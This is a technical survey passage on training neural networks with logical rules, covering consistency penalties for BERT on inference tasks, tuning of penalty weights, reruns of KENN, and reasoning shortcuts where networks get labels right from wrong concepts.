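Language models often give answers that contradict one another, and rules can describe these contradictions without labelled text. Li, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models*, tested this on natural language inference, where a model decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. They used BERT-base, which has about 110 million parameters, tiny by current standards.

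One of their rules is symmetry: if the first sentence contradicts the second, the second contradicts the first. With the product operators and the Goguen implication, the penalty for a pair is

|ln c₁ − ln c₂|,

where c₁ and c₂ are the probabilities of "contradiction" in the two orders. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 give a penalty of 1.10. Another rule is that if P implies H and H contradicts Z, then P contradicts Z. For example, "John is on a train to Berlin" implies "John is traveling to Berlin", which contradicts "John is having lunch in Berlin".

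Li and colleagues measured two violation rates. The global rate covers all test cases, and the conditional rate covers only those in which the rule's condition holds. The conditional rate is a useful check because a model that never predicted "contradiction" would have a global rate of zero for symmetry. After training on all the labels from two large data sets, BERT broke the symmetry rule in 18.1% of all cases and in 59.6% of those where it applied. For the rules about three sentences, the global rate was 4.5% and the conditional rate was 14.8%.

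More labels did little to fix this. Using all of the labels instead of 5% lowered the conditional rate for symmetry from 62.4% to 59.6%, while the rate for three sentences stayed at 14.8%. An older, weaker type of network was about as consistent as BERT.

Logic penalties sharply reduced both violation rates when Li and colleagues added reversed copies of the labelled pairs, 100,000 unlabelled pairs and 100,000 unlabelled groups of three sentences to the training data. A model trained with the penalties and 1% of the labels was much more consistent than the ordinary model trained with all of them. However, the unlabelled sentences and the test sentences were both picture captions, so the results are weaker evidence about other kinds of text.

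Accuracy did not fall, but it did not rise noticeably either. *BeliefBank* (2021) lists this work among the fine-tuning methods that did not improve accuracy, and reports only a slight gain for another method. This makes sense for symmetry, because a model can become consistent by changing the right answer to match the wrong one.

*BeliefBank* instead enforces rules outside the model. It stores the model's answers, and a separate program searches for a consistent set by reversing answers that clash strongly with the others, such as "a swallow is a fish". This improved both consistency and accuracy without further training. Under these rules, unlike symmetry, one wrong answer about swallows may conflict with several right ones, so the majority can indicate which to change.

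*Towards Logically Consistent Language Models via Probabilistic Reasoning* (2024) fine-tunes a language model with a loss based on the probability that its answers satisfy a set of facts and rules. It uses the BeliefBank questions to measure factual accuracy and self-consistency separately, which matters because the 2019 results show that one can improve greatly while the other stays the same.

### Choosing the penalty weight

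The designer cannot learn the penalty's weight, λ, by ordinary gradient descent on the training loss. The penalty is never negative, so the loss is always lowest when λ is 0. Most researchers instead try several values of λ and compare the results on held-out data.

The measure used to choose the penalty weight, λ, affects the outcome. Li and colleagues chose their weights by accuracy alone, so the gains in consistency did not come from tuning for consistency. They also reduced the held-out data in proportion to the training labels. Medina Grespan and colleagues used the average of digit accuracy and rule satisfaction, measured on 10,000 images. Their smallest training set had 1,000 labelled digits, a tenth of the number used to choose λ. Someone with only 1,000 labels could not tune λ so precisely, and might do better to train on some of the labels set aside for tuning.

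λ can also change during training. Ahmed and colleagues used semantic loss to train a network that generates levels for the game Super Mario Bros., with rules about how the parts of a pipe fit together. With a large λ from the start, the network sometimes stopped drawing pipes, which satisfies the rules, or always put them in the same places. Ahmed and colleagues solved both problems by first training without the rules and then raising λ steadily. The network had by then learned to draw sensible levels, so correcting the pipes was easier than abandoning them.

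Primal-dual methods adjust λ automatically. Nandwani, Pathak and Singla proposed one for neural networks in *A Primal-Dual Formulation for Deep Learning with Constraints* (2019). In the simplest version, the designer sets a permitted violation ε, and the program alternates between training the network and updating the weight:

new λ = max(0, old λ + step × (V − ε)).

Suppose ε is 0.05, the step size is 2 and the weight λ starts at 0. A violation of 0.30 raises λ to 0.5, and a violation of 0.15 at the next update raises it to 0.7. If the violation then falls to 0.02, λ drops to 0.64. The weight grows only while the violation exceeds ε.

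The designer still has to choose ε, but ε has a clearer meaning than λ. For a rule with known exceptions, ε should be at least the rule's error rate. If ε is 0, λ can never fall and keeps rising as long as correct labels conflict with the rule.

### Independent reruns

Independent tests of methods that train with rules are rare. *Reproduce, Replicate, Reevaluate* (Werner, Layaïda and colleagues, 2024) examined Knowledge Enhanced Neural Networks (KENN), a method by Daniele and Serafini. KENN adds layers that revise a network's predictions to satisfy the rules better, and these layers remain after training. It does not use a logic penalty. Each rule has a trainable weight that affects the predictions, so the labels can be used to judge whether a rule is useful, which is not possible with λ.

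The task was to sort scientific papers by subject, using rules under which a paper has the same subject as any paper it cites. Werner and colleagues ran the original program, wrote their own version, and tried both on two further collections of papers. The table shows the percentage of papers their version classified correctly when trained on 10% and 90% of the data.

| Collection | Network alone, 10% | With rules, 10% | Network alone, 90% | With rules, 90% |
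|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer (original test) | 55.0 | 62.9 | 74.8 | 80.6 |
| Cora | 57.6 | 76.6 | 74.3 | 91.3 |
| PubMed | 32.6 | 40.4 | 50.4 | 50.4 |

KENN clearly improved accuracy on Citeseer and Cora at every training-set size, but not consistently on PubMed. Werner and colleagues used the Citeseer settings for all three datasets, so poor tuning may partly explain the PubMed result.

Werner and colleagues could not confirm the original claim that rules help more when training data are limited. The original program showed this pattern on Citeseer, where the gain fell from 11.0 points with 10% of the data to 4.9 with 90%. In the new version, the gains at the five training sizes were 7.9, 4.4, 6.0, 5.6 and 5.8 points. Small differences between software packages can affect such results. Werner and colleagues found, for example, that the two packages chose different random starting weights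 by default.

The improvement may also come from the citation data rather than the logic, because the network alone classifies each paper without its citations, and the rules add them. A network given the citations in another way might have improved just as much.

Daniele and Serafini also reported that KENN did as well as or better than Semantic-Based Regularization, which, unlike KENN, adds a rule penalty to the loss. Werner and colleagues did not rerun that comparison, so their study is only indirect evidence about penalties. For semantic loss, the closest thing to a rerun is the sushi test by Ahmed and colleagues, a group that includes two of the method's inventors. They report valid rankings for 69.8% of people, compared with 55.3% in the original paper, even though both papers report identical results without the rule.

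## How can a network satisfy a rule without learning what was meant?

A network can fail to learn what a rule means without raising the logic penalty. It can satisfy the rule that ravens are black by never predicting "raven", but this empty satisfaction teaches it nothing about the colour of ravens. It can also take a reasoning shortcut, giving correct answers from the wrong concepts, as some networks did when they swapped 0 and 1.

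### Making the condition false

Under the Reichenbach implication, a small gradient step of size s lowers the truth degree a of "raven" by s(1 − c) and raises the truth degree c of "black" by s × a. Both a² and (1 − c)² then fall by about 2s × a(1 − c), so the difference

a² − (1 − c)²

stays the same as training proceeds. This explains the earlier example that began with 0.6 for "raven" and 0.5 for "black". The difference is 0.11, so "raven" is at √0.11, or about 0.3, when "black" reaches 1. From 0.1 for both, training ends with "raven" at 0 and "black" at only 0.11.

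The condition's value, a, falls to 0 whenever it starts below 1 − c. This is correct for a swan but wrong for a raven that the network has not learned to recognise. The outputs follow the same path under a logarithmic loss and, for a single implication, under semantic loss.

The last step of a network often makes the imbalance worse. A sigmoid with output p multiplies any correction by p(1 − p), which is tiny when p is close to 0. With 0.7 for "raven" and 0.01 for "black", the correction that reaches the rest of the network is about 0.21 for "raven" and 0.007 for "black". The signal to lower "raven" is therefore about 30 times stronger than the signal to raise "black". Van Krieken and colleagues found a similar strong imbalance between the two sides of fuzzy implications.

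### The missing 6

In *Learning with Logical Constraints but without Shortcut Satisfaction* (2024), Li, Liu and colleagues tested whether a rule could replace the labels for one digit. They removed the labels from every 6 in MNIST and supplied the rule "if the picture turned upside down shows a 9, the picture shows a 6". Takemura and Inoue repeated the test with more systems in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (July 2026). DeepProbLog computes the exact probability of a label from the network's outputs, and DeepStochLog does something similar with probabilistic grammars. The table shows percentages of the 6s in the test data.

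| Method | Upside-down 6 not read as 9 (Li and colleagues) | 6 read as 6 | Upside-down 6 not read as 9 (Takemura and Inoue) | 6 read as 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 27.4 | 0.0 | 33.0 | 0.0 |
| Semantic loss | 97.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| DeepProbLog | 78.0 | 0.0 | 93.7 | 0.0 |
| DL2 | 91.3 | 0.0 | – | – |
| LTN | – | – | 99.6 | 7.8 |
| Li and colleagues' method | 49.7 | 97.7 | 96.9 | 0.0 |
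| DeepStochLog | – | – | 35.0 | 97.7 |
| Takemura and Inoue's method | – | – | 77.7 | 92.3 |

With labels alone, the network classified most upside-down 6s as 9s, so it already had the evidence it needed to recognize a 6. Semantic loss, DeepProbLog and DL2 removed that evidence by training the network to stop classifying upside-down 6s as 9s, and it never learned to recognize 6s.

The remedy that Li and colleagues propose gives each option in an OR its own adjustable weight. The rule becomes "the upside-down picture is not a 9, or the picture is a 6", and its cost is

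τ₁ × (cost of the first option) + τ₂ × (cost of the second option),

where the weights τ₁ and τ₂ are at least 0 and add up to 1. Training lowers the cost by adjusting the weights as well as the network. If the options cost 0.7 and 0.99, equal weights give 0.845. DL2 would multiply the two costs instead. For an AND, training adjusts the weights in the opposite direction, to emphasise the part with the highest cost.

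The method also replaces the penalty weight λ with an adaptive one. It treats the rule's loss as a random quantity with variance δ² and sets δ² to the average loss at each step. The squared loss then has a weight of 1/(2δ²), which rises from 1 to 10 as the average loss falls from 0.5 to 0.05.

In the original experiment, the weights for pictures of 6s settled on the intended option, and overall accuracy reached 98.8%, close to the accuracy from training with all the labels. But nothing in the formula favours the intended option. Gradient descent moves weight towards whichever option has the lower loss at the time, which can be the empty one. This may be why the method failed completely in Takemura and Inoue's rerun. Another possible cause is too little training, because they based their run on the published code but trained for only five passes over 10,000 examples.

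The method's gains were smaller on other tasks. Li and colleagues trained a network to read handwritten sums such as "3 + 9", with the rule that two operators cannot be adjacent. With 2% of the labels, accuracy was 57.4% without the rule, 62.9% with DL2 and 65.1% with the new method. When networks predicted the shortest distance between points in a graph, the average error was 2.07 without rules, 2.68 with DL2 and 1.87 with the new method.

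Takemura and Inoue attribute their method's success to matching each network output directly to one logical statement, which they argue forces outputs close to 0 or 1. Their formula does not enforce this, because it gives the rule no penalty when "upside-down 9" and "6" are both at 0.5. NeurASP, which uses the same direct matching, also learned none of the 6s. Takemura and Inoue's method was less successful when the missing digit was 9, recognising 65.6% of the 9s, and on a second collection of handwriting, where it recognised 42.4% of the 6s.

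### Right answers from wrong concepts

In *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) define a reasoning shortcut as a set of concept outputs that fits the training labels as well as possible but does not match the true concepts. More data of the same kind cannot remove it, because the network has no errors left to correct.

The simplest case is the earlier task of telling whether two pictured digits, each 0 or 1, are different. The label is their XOR, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they are the same. A network that swaps the two digits fits every label:

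| True digits | Label | Network's reading | XOR of the reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 1 and 1 | 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 1 | 1 and 0 | 1 |
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 0 and 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 |

The data cover every combination, the labels contain no mistakes and the rule is correct, so none of these can take the blame.

If one network looks at both pictures together, it has more freedom. It can read a pair with label 0 as either "0 and 0" or "1 and 1", and it can choose separately for each of the two true pairs, which gives 2² = 4 possibilities. The pairs with label 1 allow another four. Of the 16 combinations, one is correct and 15 are shortcuts. In general, if the number of concept combinations that lead to label y is n_y, the number of readings that fit all the labels is

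product, over all labels y, of n_y to the power n_y.

There are about 5 × 10⁷⁸ ways to map every pair of digits from 0 to 9 to a pair with the same sum, so a network that reads two pictures together can get every sum right while misreading the digits. If the same network has to read each picture separately, only the correct reading gives the right sums, because c + c is different for every digit c. For XOR, a network that reads each picture separately can still swap 0 and 1 and get every answer right.

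The count covers only readings in which the network assigns concepts with full certainty, so these shortcuts are the same for semantic loss, LTN and any other relaxation that keeps the truth tables. Changing the t-norm may affect which solution training finds, but it cannot remove a shortcut from the task.

### What makes a shortcut possible

Marconato and colleagues identify four factors, each of which appears in the count:

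- The rule matters because it decides which concepts share a label. If the label is 2a + b for two true-or-false concepts, each combination has its own label and there are no shortcuts. If the label is "a or b", three combinations share a label.
- The training data may cover too few cases. If the only sums are 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, a network can read 2, 3, 4 and 5 as 4, 1, 3 and 6. Adding 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 leaves only the correct reading.
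- The loss may accept readings that a different loss would reject, such as one that merges two digits.
- The network may be too flexible, for example if it can read the same digit differently depending on the picture beside it.

*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025), an overview, describes a quick test for tasks in which the same network reads every picture. A task passes if, when all its pictures have the same value, different values lead to different labels. Addition passes because 0 + 0 and 1 + 1 differ, but XOR fails because 0 XOR 0 and 1 XOR 1 are both 0. If a task with k pictures passes, the concept error is at most of the order of the label error to the power 1/k. With two pictures, a label error of 1% is therefore compatible with a concept error of around 10%.

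### The gap between labels and concepts

In their 2023 experiments, Marconato and colleagues first gave the networks every combination of digits. When one network read both pictures together, between 83% and 100% of the trained networks learned a shortcut for addition, depending on the method. None did when the same network read each picture separately. For the XOR of three digits, the share that learned a shortcut was 100% when the pictures were read together and 0% when they were read separately. Swapping 0 and 1 in all three digits changes the label, so reading them separately is enough to prevent the shortcut.

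They then made the data incomplete and kept separate reading for the digit tasks. The table shows F1 scores out of 100.

| Task | Method | Labels | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums within even or odd digits | Semantic loss | 99.3 | 0.2 |
| Sums within even or odd digits | LTN | 98.1 | 0.3 |
| Three sums | Semantic loss | 99.5 | 0.0 |
| Three products | Semantic loss | 100.0 | 76.1 |
| The same sums and products together | Semantic loss | 100.0 | 99.8 |
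| Driving | DeepProbLog | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| Driving, with concept labels | DeepProbLog | 68.2 | 60.5 |

The first task used 16 of the 100 possible pairs and never combined an even digit with an odd one. A network can read 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 as 5, 7, 9, 1 and 3 and still get all the even sums right, such as 4 + 8 = 12 from 9 + 3. Solving the equations gives six readings for the even digits and six for the odd ones, or 36 in all, of which one is correct. (The paper counts 49.)

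The three sums were 0 + 1, 0 + 2 and 1 + 3. Only two ways of reading the digits fit them, the correct one and one that reads 0, 1, 2 and 3 as 1, 0, 1 and 4. The semantic-loss networks misread essentially every digit in all ten runs. Training can therefore lead consistently to the wrong solution, and not just because of unlucky random starting weights.

The driving task, BDD-OIA, uses real dashcam pictures. The network predicts 21 concepts, such as "red light" and "road clear", and rules turn them into four possible actions. A red light and a pedestrian both mean "stop", so the network can confuse them without making a wrong decision. By the formula above, more than 10⁹⁰⁰ readings fit the action labels. Shortcuts explain only part of the low concept score. A network trained directly on concept labels scored only 60.3, partly because some annotations were poor, so the loss from shortcuts is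 closer to 21 points than to 60.

### What the remedies cost

Labelling the concepts is the most direct remedy. In the even-and-odd task, labels for just the digits 4 and 9 leave only one reading that fits everything, but in practice this was rarely enough. The table shows concept scores for that task. "Reconstruction" means a second network must redraw the picture from the concepts and a description of the handwriting style. "Entropy" is a term that rewards the network for using all ten digits equally often.

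| Added to training | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | LTN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Reconstruction | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Entropy | 0.1 | 0.1 | 53.9 |
| Labels for 4 and 9 | 0.1 | 21.5 | 0.2 |
| Labels and entropy | 88.0 | 41.5 | 98.6 |
| All three | 96.2 | 47.2 | 98.5 |

A remedy can remove every shortcut in theory and still fail, because the count of shortcuts includes only perfect solutions, and gradient descent may not reach the one that remains. Marconato and colleagues also chose their settings mainly by label score, which would be the only option without concept labels to test on.

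A flexible network that processes its whole input at once may need concept labels for every combination of concepts, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of concepts. A large pretrained model can supply the labels with less effort, but it makes mistakes. On the driving task, concept labels lowered the label score from 71.4 to 68.2.

Training on several tasks at once worked best in the digit experiments, but it needs labels for every task, and some combinations help little. In their overview, Marconato and colleagues consider the sums 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, with a second label for whether the first digit is larger. A network that reads 2, 3, 4 and 5 as 1, 4, 3 and 6 still fits both labels. They recommend the product as the second label and state that it leaves only the correct reading. But with just these two examples, a network could still swap 4 and 5 and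 fit both labels.

Reconstruction needs no extra labels. It rules out readings that merge concepts, because a network cannot redraw both a 2 and a 3 from the same symbol. For XOR with joint reading, it reduces the 15 shortcuts to three. It does not rule out readings that swap concepts, because a swap loses no information. Complex pictures are also hard to redraw. In the even-and-odd task, reconstruction lowered LTN's label score from 98.1 to 76.3.

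Editing the rule takes little work if an expert can find a suitable addition. For example, adding that red and green lights never appear together helps the network distinguish red lights from pedestrians, provided the data include pedestrians at green lights. But nobody can add a condition to the rules of arithmetic without changing what addition means. Another remedy is to give the network a few labelled examples of each concept and make it classify new pictures by their similarity to these prototypes. This works only if the concepts form separate groups. According to the overview by Marconato and colleagues, none of the remedies tested on the driving task removed all its shortcuts.

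Ensembles such as BEARS can reveal when the labels leave the concepts undecided. BEARS trains several networks to differ in the concepts they predict. On the XOR task, one network might classify a picture as 0 and another as 1, though both predict the correct label. Their average of 0.5 shows the user that the concept is unreliable. The user can then spend a limited labelling budget on the concepts where the networks differ most. This method requires training several networks, and it flags unreliable concepts without correcting them. The networks must be trained to differ, because ten ordinary networks trained on the three sums would all have predicted the same wrong digits.

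### Adding sums one at a time

Takemura and Inoue tested how much extra data it takes to remove a shortcut. They used MNIST-Half, a benchmark that begins with the sums 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4. If the network chooses among the digits 0 to 4, three ways of reading the digits give the correct sums, and the two wrong ones misread every 2, 3 and 4. Adding 0 + 2 = 2 leaves only the correct reading. The table shows the percentage of digits that each system recognised.

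| System | Four sums | With 0 + 2 | With 0 + 2, 0 + 3 and 0 + 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takemura and Inoue's method | 41.1 | 68.3 | 99.5 |
| NeurASP | 41.1 | 97.4 | 99.3 |
| Semantic loss | 19.1 | 19.1 | 27.1 |
| LTN | 19.1 | 19.1 | 19.1 |
| DeepProbLog | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

They conclude that systems with a direct match between outputs and statements escape shortcuts more easily. The numbers support a different explanation for the lower rows. Any network that fits 0 + 0 = 0 and 0 + 1 = 1 must read 0 and 1 correctly, and these digits make up about 41% of the test pictures, so a score of 41.1% is what a shortcut produces. Scores of 19.1% and 0.2% are too low for a shortcut, so those networks failed to learn the sums at all, which could be due to the settings or the encoding.

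The rules that Takemura and Inoue print to illustrate their method list only the intended digits, such as 2 and 3 for a sum of 5, which would amount to concept labels. But the method scored 41.1% on the four sums, which suggests that the experiment used an encoding that revealed less about the intended digits.

The same study compares t-norms on ordinary MNIST addition, where every pair of digits can appear. Each system trained on 10,000 examples, and the accuracies are averages over ten runs:

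| Operators | Digits recognised (%) |
|---|---|
| Product | 91.7 |
| Product, computed with logarithms | 90.5 |
| Takemura and Inoue's method | 88.5 |
| Łukasiewicz | 87.5 |
| Gödel | 82.9 |

The order agrees with most earlier comparisons, but the top two rows compute the same function, so their 1.2-point difference comes from numerical details and chance. The 1-point gap between the new method and Łukasiewicz is therefore weak evidence that either is better. The new method also scores 95.4% on MNIST addition elsewhere in the paper, well above every row here. Only Gödel's score is clearly lower than the rest. The flat regions of the Łukasiewicz AND did limited harm, probably because each rule had only a few conditions.

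### What a low logic loss certifies

A logic loss of zero means at most that the network's outputs satisfy the written rule on the inputs the program checked. That can be enough. Marconato and colleagues point out in their overview that a shortcut does no harm to someone who needs only accurate, valid labels on data like the training data.

The concepts a network learns matter when someone reuses them. Suppose a car has learned to treat pedestrians as red lights, and an engineer transfers its network to an ambulance with the rule that it may pass red lights in an emergency. The ambulance would then drive on when there are people in the road. The car's explanations would also be wrong, since it would stop for a pedestrian and report a red light that wasn't there. Formal verification has the same problem, because a proof that the car stops whenever "pedestrian" is true doesn't show that it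 stops for pedestrians if the concept means something else.

Empty satisfaction is easy to detect without labels by measuring the conditional violation rate, which is how often the network breaks the rule when it accepts the rule's condition. In the missing-6 experiment by Li and colleagues, the network trained with semantic loss broke the rule on only 3% of the 6s. But it accepted the condition only for those 3%, so its conditional violation rate was 100%.

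Detecting a shortcut takes either a sample of concept labels or an analysis of the task. A program called countrss estimates the number of shortcuts before training by reducing the problem to counting the solutions of a logical formula. It assumes that the network reads each concept separately. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) treats the same problem as constraint satisfaction, searching for every assignment of meanings that satisfies all the constraints. In its example, four network outputs stand for four digits, and the given sums still hold if 1 and 2 are swapped. Its procedure can certify that only the intended meanings fit. This requires more than checking that no two concepts can be swapped, because some shortcuts rearrange three or more.

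Under semantic loss, a network that fits the labels perfectly is guaranteed to learn the correct concepts if each picture determines its concepts, the concepts determine the label, and the task has no shortcuts of the kind these programs look for. The theorem assumes unlimited data and covers only the concept combinations that appear in training.
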